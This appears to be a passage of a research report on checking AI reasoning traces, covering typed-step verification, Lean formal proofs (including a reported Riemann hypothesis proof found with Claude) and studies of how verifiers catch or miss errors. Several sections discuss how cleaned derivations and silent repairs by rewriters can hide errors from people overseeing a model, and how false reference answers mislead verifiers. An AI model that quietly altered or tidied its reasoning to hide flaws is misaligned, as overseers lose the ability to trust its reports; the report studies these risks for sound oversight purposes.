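The guess in the counting trace, that two in every three values of n work, is consistent with everything in the problem, so it will probably pass if the translator records it as an assumption. The auditor should reject it if it is recorded as a deduction from the nine cases. The verdict therefore depends on a label that the translator chooses after reading the trace. A simple precaution would be to list every assumption that appears only after the second call and treat each one as unproved.

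### The running example in typed steps

In this format, the context for version B (the proof from remainders) contains only the fact that n is a whole number from 1 to 100. The starting state contains one variable, N = 100. The four steps of the proof become ten.

| Step | Type | Content | Premises | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DEDUCE | 2 divides n(n+1) for every n | the fact | model |
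| 2 | DEDUCE | 6 divides n(n+1) exactly when 3 does | 1 | model |
| 3 | DEDUCE | 3 divides n(n+1) exactly when n leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 3 | the fact | model |
| 4 | DEDUCE | n works exactly when it leaves remainder 0 or 2 | 2, 3 | model |
| 5 | COMPUTE | blocks = (N − 1)/3, which is 33 | the fact | program |
| 6 | DEDUCE | each block of three contains exactly two n that work, so per_block = 2 | 4 | model |
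| 7 | COMPUTE | count = blocks × per_block, which is 66 | 5, 6 | program |
| 8 | COMPUTE | rest = N − 3 × blocks, which is 1 | 5 | program |
| 9 | DEDUCE | 100 leaves remainder 1, so it fails | 4, 8 | model |
| 10 | CONCLUDE | the count is 66 | 7, 9 | model |

The program checks the three steps that a reader is least likely to get wrong. It would catch a slip such as 34 blocks instead of 33. But if step 3 had "remainder 0 or 1", all three calculations would still pass, and only the model's audit could find the mistake. Every DEDUCE step here except perhaps step 4 needs the "direct" rule, so naming the rule adds little. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their small set of rules forces some reasoning into coarse steps, and they would like to add case analysis and induction.

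Even so, the format makes the audit easier. The auditor of step 3 judges one short claim from one fact, whereas a reader of version B must first find that claim inside a sentence. But the format requires more model calls, because the number of calls grows with the number of steps and each round of repair needs a new translation.

### How accurate the translation and the verdicts are

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues had a model grade 400 translations of robot plans from 1 to 10. The grade measured how well the steps captured the original reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct, so it roughly measures fidelity. Translations averaged 7.72 when VeryTrace reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it reached the wrong one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that better translation goes with better verification, but the gap is smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.57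 and 0.81).

The level of the scores matters more than the gap. In the grading instructions, 7 or 8 means "mostly faithful with minor omissions, additions, or rephrasings", so the typical translation changed something. A grader can consider an addition minor even when it supplies a premise that the original argument lacked.

Another appendix reports a test of the verifier by itself on the GSM8K portion of ProcessBench, which consists of school arithmetic problems. VeryTrace accepted 9.7 percent of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of the sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 derivations are faulty. At these rates, VeryTrace would accept about 10 of the faulty ones, so about 1 percent of the accepted derivations would be wrong. It would also reject about 103 sound derivations along with 90 faulty ones, so more than half of its rejections would be false alarms. Harder mathematics would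 probably give worse figures, because more steps would need a model's judgment.

The main results measure something else, namely how often the final answer was right after verification and repair.

| Model | AIME 2025, alone → VeryTrace | Planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3% → 26.7% | 8.7% → 36.3% | 36.7% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 53.3% → 80.0% | 40.0% → 78.0% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
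| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 83.3% → 90.0% | 60.3% → 89.3% | 36.0% → 70.0% |

The Thinking model did all the translating and auditing, so the two weaker models had help from a stronger one. The last row is the fairest comparison, and its planning result is impressive. On the other two tests, a simpler method called Chain-of-Verification came close or did slightly better. In this method, the model writes questions to check its own draft. It scored 86.7 percent on AIME and 70.3 percent on family relationships.

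A higher score after repair doesn't show whether the original reasoning was correct, because the model has seen the error report and may have written a new argument. If no version passes within five rounds, VeryTrace returns the last answer anyway, so its answer may be unverified.

### Recording the steps as a program runs

Translation is necessary when a model has reasoned in prose. If a program solves the problem instead, it can record each operation as it runs, and nobody has to reconstruct the steps later. Bruno (2026) built such a system in *Moxia*. A language model, when the system uses one, rewrites the problem in a narrow format. An algebra program then finds the answer or returns no answer.

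One example is to count the ways seven people can sit around a round table if no two of three named people are adjacent. The language model writes only that n = 7 and k = 3. The program counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people, with four gaps between them. It then counts 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to put the three named people into different gaps, and multiplies to get 144. A separate component turns the record of these operations into sentences. It contains no language model and has no access to the problem, so it can't add a step that the program didn't perform.

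The explanation is therefore faithful by construction, which no method that starts from a model's trace can guarantee, but it can still be wrong. An earlier version was given the problem of finding the probability of rolling more than 4 with a fair die. The model passed on the condition correctly, but the program had no rule for it, so it counted zero matching outcomes and answered 0 instead of 1/3. An exact record of that run would have included the error. Bruno changed the program so that it declines to answer when it doesn't recognise a condition.

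On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly, declined 220 and got none wrong. Bruno designed its 5,741 routes, each for one kind of problem, using the problem types in both the training and test sets, so the score measures how much of this collection the routes cover. Bruno makes no claim about unseen problems. The approach is limited because somebody has to write a routine for each kind of problem in advance, whereas people use reasoning models largely for problems that nobody has written a routine for.

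### What changes with a proof checker

Full formalization removes the model audits. The usual language is Lean, which has a large library of formal mathematics called Mathlib. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so users can cross-check a result. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

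The answer to the counting problem looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem count_is_66 :
  ((Finset.Icc 1 100).filter (fun n => 6 ∣ n * (n + 1))).card = 66
```

`Finset.Icc 1 100` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to 100, `filter` keeps those for which 6 divides n(n+1), and `card` counts them. A translator can prove the theorem by following version B or by having Lean test all 100 numbers, which requires almost no argument. The kernel accepts both proofs, so its acceptance doesn't show which one resembles the model's reasoning.

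Version A can't become a complete Lean proof because it keeps the model's unproved pattern. The translator can state the pattern as a separate claim and write `sorry` where its proof should be. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and confirms that the rest follows if the pattern holds. `sorry` is a standard way to mark a gap, much like the "(asserted)" that the strict rewriting prompt required. An instruction to deliver a file without `sorry` removes that option and, like OPV's ban on logical gaps, encourages undisclosed repairs.

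### Shortening the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

When the theorem is fixed and a kernel checks every version, a rewriter can make changes that would be reckless in prose. The largest example so far began on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. This function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

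The proof had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Only one of those files contained comments. Alpöge wrote in the announcement that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately"; thezvi quotes the announcement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Outside programmers tried deletion first. In their project, rh-trim, they mapped the proof and used automatic tools to remove everything the final theorems didn't use. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this saved at most about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled.

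This is the backward selection of the previous section, but in Lean the links between results are exact, so no labeller has to guess them. Selection still removed little, because almost everything in the proof was on the path to the theorem. The project found that the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the text. Most of the rest built the tools for it, including a good deal of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Selection can remove steps that an argument doesn't use, but it can't make a roundabout argument more direct.

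Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions in a repository called grh-lean.

| Version | Lines of code | With comments and blank lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | about 17.4 million |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

Sernau disclosed only part of the method. ITHome quotes him as saying that he expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then packed it up again. This let him simplify across file boundaries, which the outside project's deletions could not do. Some parts needed completely new arguments. For example, the rewriting eliminated everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem in number theory. According to the repository's description, Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave directions and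 suggestions.

The team then repeated the checks on the new versions, which contain no `sorry` and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel, several independent checkers, and an official comparison tool all accepted them. They prove the same five main theorems as the original. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran their own successful checks. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, but an ordinary 12-core computer with a compiled copy of Mathlib can build the new version in one or two hours.

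In prose, this would be silent repair on an enormous scale. A rewriter that replaced over 99 percent of a text, including some of its arguments, could have introduced an error anywhere, so a reader would have to check it all again from the first page. Here the kernel checked the rewritten proof, so the rewriting did not put the theorem at risk.

The kernel doesn't guarantee that the compact version follows the original argument. Someone who wants to know how the original proof dealt with a particular difficulty can't rely on the compact version, since that part may have a new argument. The 17 million lines of the original contain the final argument but don't record how Alpöge and Claude found it. Serious work began on October 6 and went through several approaches before the breakthrough on November 15, as HeadTopics recounts from Alpöge's statement.

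The two new versions also show that the shortest proof isn't the easiest to read. The readable version has about four times as much code as the compact one, with guides to its structure and much more explanation.

### Turning the proof back into prose

Mathematicians want to understand the proof as well as trust it, which requires a translation in the other direction. Rubinstein has gone furthest in explaining the central idea. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, he wrote an account whose second version, dated November 22, runs to 265 pages. Techno-Science notes that it still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that his analysis sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible, and to use the conflict between that requirement and a limit on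 their size.

Others are reconstructing the whole proof. A project called rh-lean-roadmap has produced 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has produced 1,155. Both let a reader follow the argument step by step and connect it to the Lean code. ITHome's estimate that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages is unreliable because it depends on Alpöge's remark that a written version of the original ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said the remark was a joke.

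Writing these accounts raises the problems of rewriting again. AI did much of the work on the two long ones, and Root.cz reports that no independent reviewer has yet checked either in full. Lean can't check the prose, so the proof will still compile if a writer, human or machine, omits a lemma's condition in the prose or describes a step too vaguely to match the code. The parts that Claude had worked out were outside Alpöge's expertise, so he described them from a machine-written summary, warned that his description "might make zero sense", and referred doubtful readers to the Lean code.

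The long accounts are useful for checking because they are connected to the code. If a paragraph names the formal result it explains, a reader who doubts the paragraph can look up the exact statement. The same practice would help with an ordinary clean derivation, where each sentence could refer to a formal step as well as to a passage of the trace.

### Whether the formal statement matches the problem

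Neither form of translation guarantees that the formal problem matches the original one. Lean confirms that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but it "cannot confirm that the claim is the famous problem", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

The counting problem shows how small the error can be. In Lean, `Finset.range 100` describes the 100 whole numbers from 0 to 99. A translator that used it in place of `Finset.Icc 1 100` would include 0, which meets the problem's condition because 6 divides 0, and leave out 100, which doesn't meet it. The count would then be 67. Lean would accept a proof of this, since it is a true statement about a slightly different set. By coincidence, 67 is also the answer that the model withdrew in its trace, so the wrong theorem might look like support for that answer.

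Translation can also change what a calculation means. Dividing whole numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so 2 × 100 / 3 is 66. A translator that copied the trace's operations using whole numbers would miss the rounding up to 67, subtract 1 from 66 and get 65. A grader who saw only the Lean file would blame the model for the translator's mistake.

Moxia writes a Lean theorem for many of its answers, and Bruno had Lean check every theorem that accompanied an answer on the MATH test. Seven theorems failed on the first attempt, although the corresponding answers were all correct. Two of the seven were false, one because it omitted the leading coefficient of an expression and the other because it used a vector from the wrong place in the problem. Bruno repaired or withdrew all seven, and the 3,142 theorems in the final release compile.

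Lean exposed those two errors only because the altered statements happened to be false. If dropping a coefficient had produced a different true statement, as using the wrong range does in the counting problem, the theorem would have compiled. As Bruno writes, a theorem "does not certify that the problem was read correctly". VeryTrace has the same weakness. The trace can't influence its first call, but that call can still misread the problem, and every later check relies on its reading.

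A formal proof can also establish less than it seems to if it relies on unproved assumptions. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly three external axioms, all declared. These stand in for theorems from the literature, and Root.cz points out that somebody still has to confirm that each axiom matches the theorem it cites. Readers can find the axioms easily because they are declared, but comparing them with the theorems takes someone who understands both.

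The Riemann hypothesis is close to the best case for checking that a formal statement matches the intended one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on the formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem is identical to the definition already in Mathlib. Sutherland checked for hidden assumptions and used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That fairly describes the risk of an error in the proof, but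 it was the work on the statement that ruled out a correct proof of something other than the Riemann hypothesis.

An ordinary problem has no ready-made definition in a library, so the translator writes the statement from scratch, and often nobody else reads it. A team can partly make up for this by having two models formalize the problem separately, without access to the trace, and then proving in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. It can also test the statement on smaller cases that are easy to work out by hand, but some cases won't reveal an error. If the counting problem stops at 9 instead of 100, the right range and the wrong one both give 6, because the wrong range includes 0 instead of 9 and both numbers satisfy the condition. If it stops at 10, the right range still gives 6, but the wrong one gives 7.

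## Checking the clean derivation for errors

When a derivation stays in ordinary language, a person or a model has to judge its steps. The available evidence supports the following procedure.

1. Tell the verifier what counts as an error, including missing support.
2. Ask for the first wrong step and the reason it is wrong.
3. Withhold the reference answer until the verifier has committed to a verdict.
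4. Collect several verdicts, preferably from different models.
5. Send disagreements to a person, with a sample of the cases on which the verdicts agree.

Much of this evidence comes from one experiment in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The models wrote their 237 solutions in numbered steps, and the experimenters planted no errors. The solutions are tidier than raw traces but still contain some exploration and self-correction. Eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then checked the solutions.

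### Deciding what counts as an error

Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that contains a false statement about the problem, physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier steps. The statement counts even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. A model can try an approach and drop it without making an error, as long as it states nothing false along the way. If a problem has a body fall from height R and the solution uses 2R from step 2 onward, the first error is in step 2, even if a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. Annotators therefore don't have to work out which mistake caused the wrong answer.

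Under these rules, omitting a proof or making a plausible claim without support is not an error unless the claim is false. This suits the experiment but is too lenient for checking a derivation. In the counting problem, the first false statement in the raw trace is the total of 67, which the model withdraws one step later. Version A, which keeps the unproved pattern, contains no false statement, so a verifier following these rules would pass it. To catch the gap, the verifier must also be told to mark a step as wrong if its premises don't support it or if it leaves out a case.

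Missing support is also the hardest kind of error to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' explanations of moral judgments about scenes with images, and showed each of 800 people one explanation. Participants reported an error in 39 percent of the explanations that omitted a premise or step, compared with 69 percent of those with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail. They also reported errors in 16 percent of the sound explanations. Six models also caught omissions less often (30 to 68 percent) than contradictions (70 to 94 percent).

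The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With a generic prompt, a model caught 31 percent of the omissions. When the prompt listed the types of error, the model caught 79 percent, with the same false alarm rate of 20 percent. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90 percent but made the model flag half of the sound explanations. Moral explanations are not proofs, and some of the omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. Even so, a verifier asked only whether there is an error will probably miss many gaps it could find.

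### Asking for the first wrong step

A yes-or-no verdict can be right by accident. In the physics experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 94.5 percent of all solutions, so it caught 97 percent of the faulty ones but passed only 8 percent of the sound ones. Requiring the verifier to give the number of the faulty step, as Wu and colleagues do in the OPV prompt, exposes this kind of guessing. Without the reference answer, the eight verifiers flagged an average of 62 percent of the faulty solutions but named the correct step in only 26 percent.

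Experts also find it hard to agree on the step. Yeadon and colleagues obtained two sets of labels, one from physicists and one from language models. The physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 marked all of them, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 then marked the solutions independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The lead author combined the two sets, settling disagreements without knowing which set each label came from.

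The two sides agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6 percent of the solutions they both covered, and on whether there was an error for 79.3 percent. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent expected by chance. In the final labels, 130 solutions have a right answer and no error, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but contain an error.

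Because the labels are uncertain, a verifier that picks a different step from the labeled one may still be right. On 19 solutions where both sides and the final label agreed on the step, the verifiers found it 38 percent of the time. A verifier should therefore give its reason too. If it reports only "Step 12 is wrong", a reader has to recheck the whole step, whereas the error reports that Zhong and colleagues generate can state that a calculation gives 42 where the recorded value is 35.

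### Hiding the reference answer

Showing a verifier the correct answer appears to make it much better at checking solutions. The table gives averages over the eight verifiers. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the share of faulty solutions that a verifier flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the verifier sees | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
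|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, no reference answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The same, with the answer marked as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The same, with the answer marked as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| No answer at first, then the correct answer and a chance to revise | 0.783 | 0.418 |
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |

The improvement in finding errors came from the solutions with wrong answers, where giving the verifiers the correct answer raised the share flagged by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 right-answer solutions that contained an error, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. This is no evidence of a gain, but it doesn't establish a decline. The prompt had warned the verifiers that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

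A program that only checked final answers against the correct ones would do better than the average verifier on this test. It would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and none of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of (83/107 + 1)/2 = 0.888. But it would miss every error in a solution with a correct final answer, and it couldn't identify which step was wrong in any solution.

Yeadon and colleagues then tested the effect of the answer directly. They gave seven of the verifiers 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own answer as the known correct one. The verifiers flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points fewer than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a verifier had pinpointed the first error without being given an answer. Verifiers passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer,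 compared with 2 when given the true one.

In the reverse swap, Yeadon and colleagues took 50 sound solutions and presented another model's wrong answer as the correct one. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 83 percent of the new flags, the verifier located the error in a reasoning step instead of the conclusion, so it was reporting errors in sound steps to explain why the solution's answer differed from the one presented as correct.

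False reference answers also misled stronger verifiers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no reference answer and 19 percent when it received a false one that matched the solution's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 84 and 27 percent. This can happen unintentionally because reference answers are sometimes wrong. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had an answer that they judged incorrect or physically defective. A verifier given one of these answers is less likely to flag a solution that reproduces it.

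A reference answer is still useful once the verifier has given a verdict without it. This order produced the best score for locating errors, 0.418. Of the solutions they had previously passed, verifiers who then saw the answer flagged 94 percent of those with wrong answers, but only 18 percent of the faulty ones with right answers. Seeing the answer also made them withdraw correct flags on faulty solutions with right answers, 18.9 points more often than when they were simply asked to reconsider. A careful procedure therefore keeps the original flag on record even if the final answer is right.

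### Several verdicts, and a person for the disagreements

Disagreements between verifiers should go to a person, because neither a single flag nor a majority vote is a satisfactory rule for rejecting solutions. Grok 4.3, one of the eight verifiers, flagged 42.6 percent of the faulty solutions and 16.3 percent of the sound ones. Suppose five verifiers have these rates and make their mistakes independently. If one flag is enough to reject a solution, they reject 94 percent of the faulty solutions but also 59 percent of the sound ones. If rejection takes a majority, they reject only 3 percent of the sound solutions but catch just 36 percent of the faulty ones, fewer than a single verifier does. A person who examines every flagged solution can clear the false alarms.

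Real verifiers don't make independent mistakes. Park and colleagues had a model check each of a set of explanations five times. It caught the contradictions every time but missed 58 percent of the omissions in all five checks. Asking the same model the same question again mostly helps with errors that it sometimes catches. Different models, or a prompt that names the kind of error being missed, are more likely to help with the rest.

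Checking the derivation with a different model from the one that wrote it is a sensible precaution, although the evidence is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that three reasoning models were worse at finding errors in their own traces than in other models' traces. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 percent lower on its own traces. In the physics experiment, two verifiers came from the same model families as two of the solvers. Neither showed a consistent bias, but the test could only have detected a large one.

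The reviewer also needs some protection from bias. In the study of moral explanations, participants who agreed with the model's judgment tended to report fewer errors. Those who missed an error trusted the flawed explanation about as much as others trusted a sound one. It is therefore better to hide the sources of the derivation and the competing objections from the reviewer, as Yeadon and colleagues did for their lead author. Verifiers can also agree on a wrong verdict, so the reviewer should examine some undisputed cases, as OPV's annotators did.

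Sending a flagged derivation back to the model for another attempt is tempting, but it can do harm. Let p be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of right answers that it spoils. A retry raises accuracy only if pR is greater than (1 − p)D, which means

p > D / (R + D).

If a retry repairs 20 percent of wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of right ones, retrying flagged answers raises accuracy only when more than a third of them are wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives this condition and reports that no retry policy in its tests improved accuracy significantly. As with VeryTrace's repairs, a successful retry doesn't show that the original argument was sound.

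### Which errors remain after cleaning

The 24 solutions that contain errors but reach the right answer show how cleaning affects the errors a verifier has to find. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these solutions by the role of the error. The middle columns of the table give the average share that the verifiers flagged, and the last column follows from what a clean derivation should leave out.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer | Should it survive cleaning? |
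|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory passage, or later repaired | 8 | 45% | 36% | no |
| In a side claim that the answer doesn't need | 7 | 45% | 38% | no |
| In a calculation, without affecting the conclusion | 7 | 57% | 55% | yes |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | 88% | 56% | yes |

In one of the repaired errors, the model first gave the rank of a matrix as 1, then correctly calculated it as d several steps later. One of the side claims was a false statement about a transmitted wave's phase, in a problem that asked only for its amplitude. In the third group, a model used the wrong sign in two places, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

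Only two solutions had a substantive error in the argument for the answer. One question was whether a resonance frequency rises or falls when someone puts a mute on a violin's bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but it reasoned from the decrease in amplitude, which is the wrong quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model's count was right, but its argument relied on the false claim that the nonzero values come in equal pairs. The two relevant values are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14.

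Good cleaning would therefore remove the errors from 15 of the 24 solutions, where they don't affect the answer, and leave errors in the other nine. A perfect verifier that rejects a text at its first false statement would reject all 24 original solutions but only nine of the clean versions, including the two whose arguments fail. This helps someone who wants to know whether the argument supports the answer, but it hides errors in the model's reasoning from someone who is grading or overseeing it.

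Cleaning keeps the important errors only if the rewriter reproduces them faithfully. A rewriter could repair the violin argument by changing "amplitude" to "frequency", and no verifier of the clean text would notice. Two failures in 237 solutions are also too few to establish how common such failures are. The lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 solutions, and the labelling process used the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers.

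### Right answers with invalid traces

Artificial problems let a program measure the gap between right answers and valid reasoning more precisely. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of arithmetic word problems that records which quantities each step must use. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces without unnecessary steps. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the test problems up to 23.

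In one problem, every manatee has 18 ilea (sections of the intestine) and as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh. Each marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. The question is how many organs there are in a marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the model keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. A marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 glands and 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16. The marsh therefore has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which reduces to 14.

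The program checks that a trace

- uses only names that it has already defined;
- calculates each quantity from the inputs that the problem prescribes;
- gets the arithmetic right;
- ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

If the model adds the number of *manatees* to the number of ilea, it still computes 21 + 18 and gets the right answer. But the trace fails the second check, because a manatee's organs are its ilea and its glands, so this step should use the number of glands, which is also 21.

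Of the model's right answers, 0.5 percent had invalid traces on problems with 15 operations, 7.5 percent on problems with 20, and 31.6 percent (750 of 2,376) on the hardest problems, which had 23. Doubling the amount of training did not close the gap between right answers and valid traces.

| Why the trace was invalid | Number |
|---|---|
| The program could not parse it | 352 |
| It used an undefined name, a wrong order or a repeated definition | 14 |
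| It contained an arithmetic error | 0 |
| A step used the wrong inputs but kept the right value | 234 |
| A wrong value was later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reached the answer, which happened to match | 20 |
| A wrong value was never used again | 4 |
| It defined a quantity that was not in the problem | 6 |
| Other mismatch with the problem | 1 |

In 384 of the 750 traces, or about 16 percent of all the right answers, a verifier that only redid the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when someone compares the trace with the problem. This supports listing every step's premises, as the formal methods in the previous section do.

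The program checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them, so it accepted the traces for 109 wrong answers on the hardest problems. Comparing the final answer with a reference catches these, which is a good reason to run both checks and record the results separately.

The 31.6 percent is not an estimate for current reasoning models, because the model tested was tiny and the hardest problems were well beyond its training. Arithmetic modulo 23 also makes lucky answers more likely, since there are only 23 possible values and about 15 percent of the answers are zero. By comparison, 24 of the 154 right answers in the physics experiment, or 16 percent, came with an error of some kind, and only two with a failed argument. For current models too, a right answer is probably weaker evidence of valid reasoning on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones.

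An invalid trace can still help a model reach its answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces with the words scrambled in roughly the first tenth of the sentences. None of its traces passed the check, yet it answered 60.1 percent of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0 percent for the model trained on clean traces. Rejecting a trace therefore shows that the written argument fails, but not that writing it was no help to the model.

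### Whether clean text is easier to check

To settle this question, researchers would have to give the same verifier a raw trace and a clean derivation made from it, then compare how well it finds their shared errors in each. Existing comparisons are less direct.

The oldest evidence is DeltaBench, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues. It contains 1,236 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Graduates in the relevant subjects labelled each trace section by section. On average, a trace had 16 sections, and 27 percent of the reasoning was redundant. Models had to find every faulty section. The best, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4, though today's models would score much higher. Scores were markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. This suggests that shortening a trace would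 help, but the long and short traces came from different problems, and the long ones may have contained subtler errors.

*NCV* (2025) describes a method that splits a long chain of reasoning into small pieces and asks the verifier a yes-or-no question about each. This method located errors better than a single check of the whole text. In the physics experiment, however, verifiers that saw one step at a time were worse at both detecting and locating errors than those that saw the whole solution. The step-by-step verifiers could not see later steps, and each extra verdict was another chance of a false alarm. A clean derivation with numbered steps avoids the first problem if the verifier receives all of it at once.

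Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, compared reading the whole output with reading only the part after the thinking. Their verifier, with about 2 million parameters, reads the model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally as it writes) at the end of each step, rather than the text. They trained it to rank attempts with right answers above attempts with wrong ones, and tested it on competition problems from MATH-500.

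| Model that wrote the attempts | Part the verifier reads | Accuracy of the chosen attempt | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | trace and solution section | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | solution section only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | trace and solution section | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | solution section only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

The accuracy column gives the share of problems on which the verifier's top-ranked attempt out of eight had the right answer. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that the verifier ranks a right attempt above a wrong one for the same problem, and guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out the trace clearly improved the ranking but barely changed accuracy. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of a trace may reflect a wrong idea that the model later abandons.

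This result provides little evidence about readers of text. The model computes the hidden states in the solution section after processing the whole trace, so they can contain information from the trace. A person or model given only the section's text can't access those states. The verifier also predicts only whether the answer is right, without checking individual steps.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested LLM judges on answers with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and got only 23 percent right. When it judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised the share it accepted from 58 to 88 percent and lowered its share of correct verdicts from 58 to 33 percent. Stronger judges became more accurate when they saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1's share of correct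 verdicts rose from 63 to 76 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 76 to 84 percent, although Claude also rejected more right answers.

Even the strong judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues think its traces looked especially plausible. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, so a verifier that can reason before answering might be less swayed by plausible traces. Still, the results suggest that removing the trace may help a weak verifier but can deprive a strong one of useful evidence.

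A checker may also accept a clean derivation because of its style. When Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49 to 18 percent. Cleaning removes irrelevant sentences, so it may raise the acceptance rate even when the argument stays the same. In the study of moral explanations, people reported errors in 50 percent of the hedged explanations and 41 percent of the confident ones. So a rewriter that changes "maybe" to "therefore" could make a reader less likely to object.

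A shorter text gives a verifier less to read but also less evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary can remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how confident the model was. An example from Tu and colleagues shows that one such remark can matter. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, a model answered 1958. In its trace, the model noted that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, but it chose 1958 as the "commonly accepted" date. The reference answer is 1957, and strong judges that could read the trace rejected 1958. A clean derivation of 1958 would probably omit the remark about 1957, because the model had abandoned it.

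## Testing whether the clean derivation matches the trace

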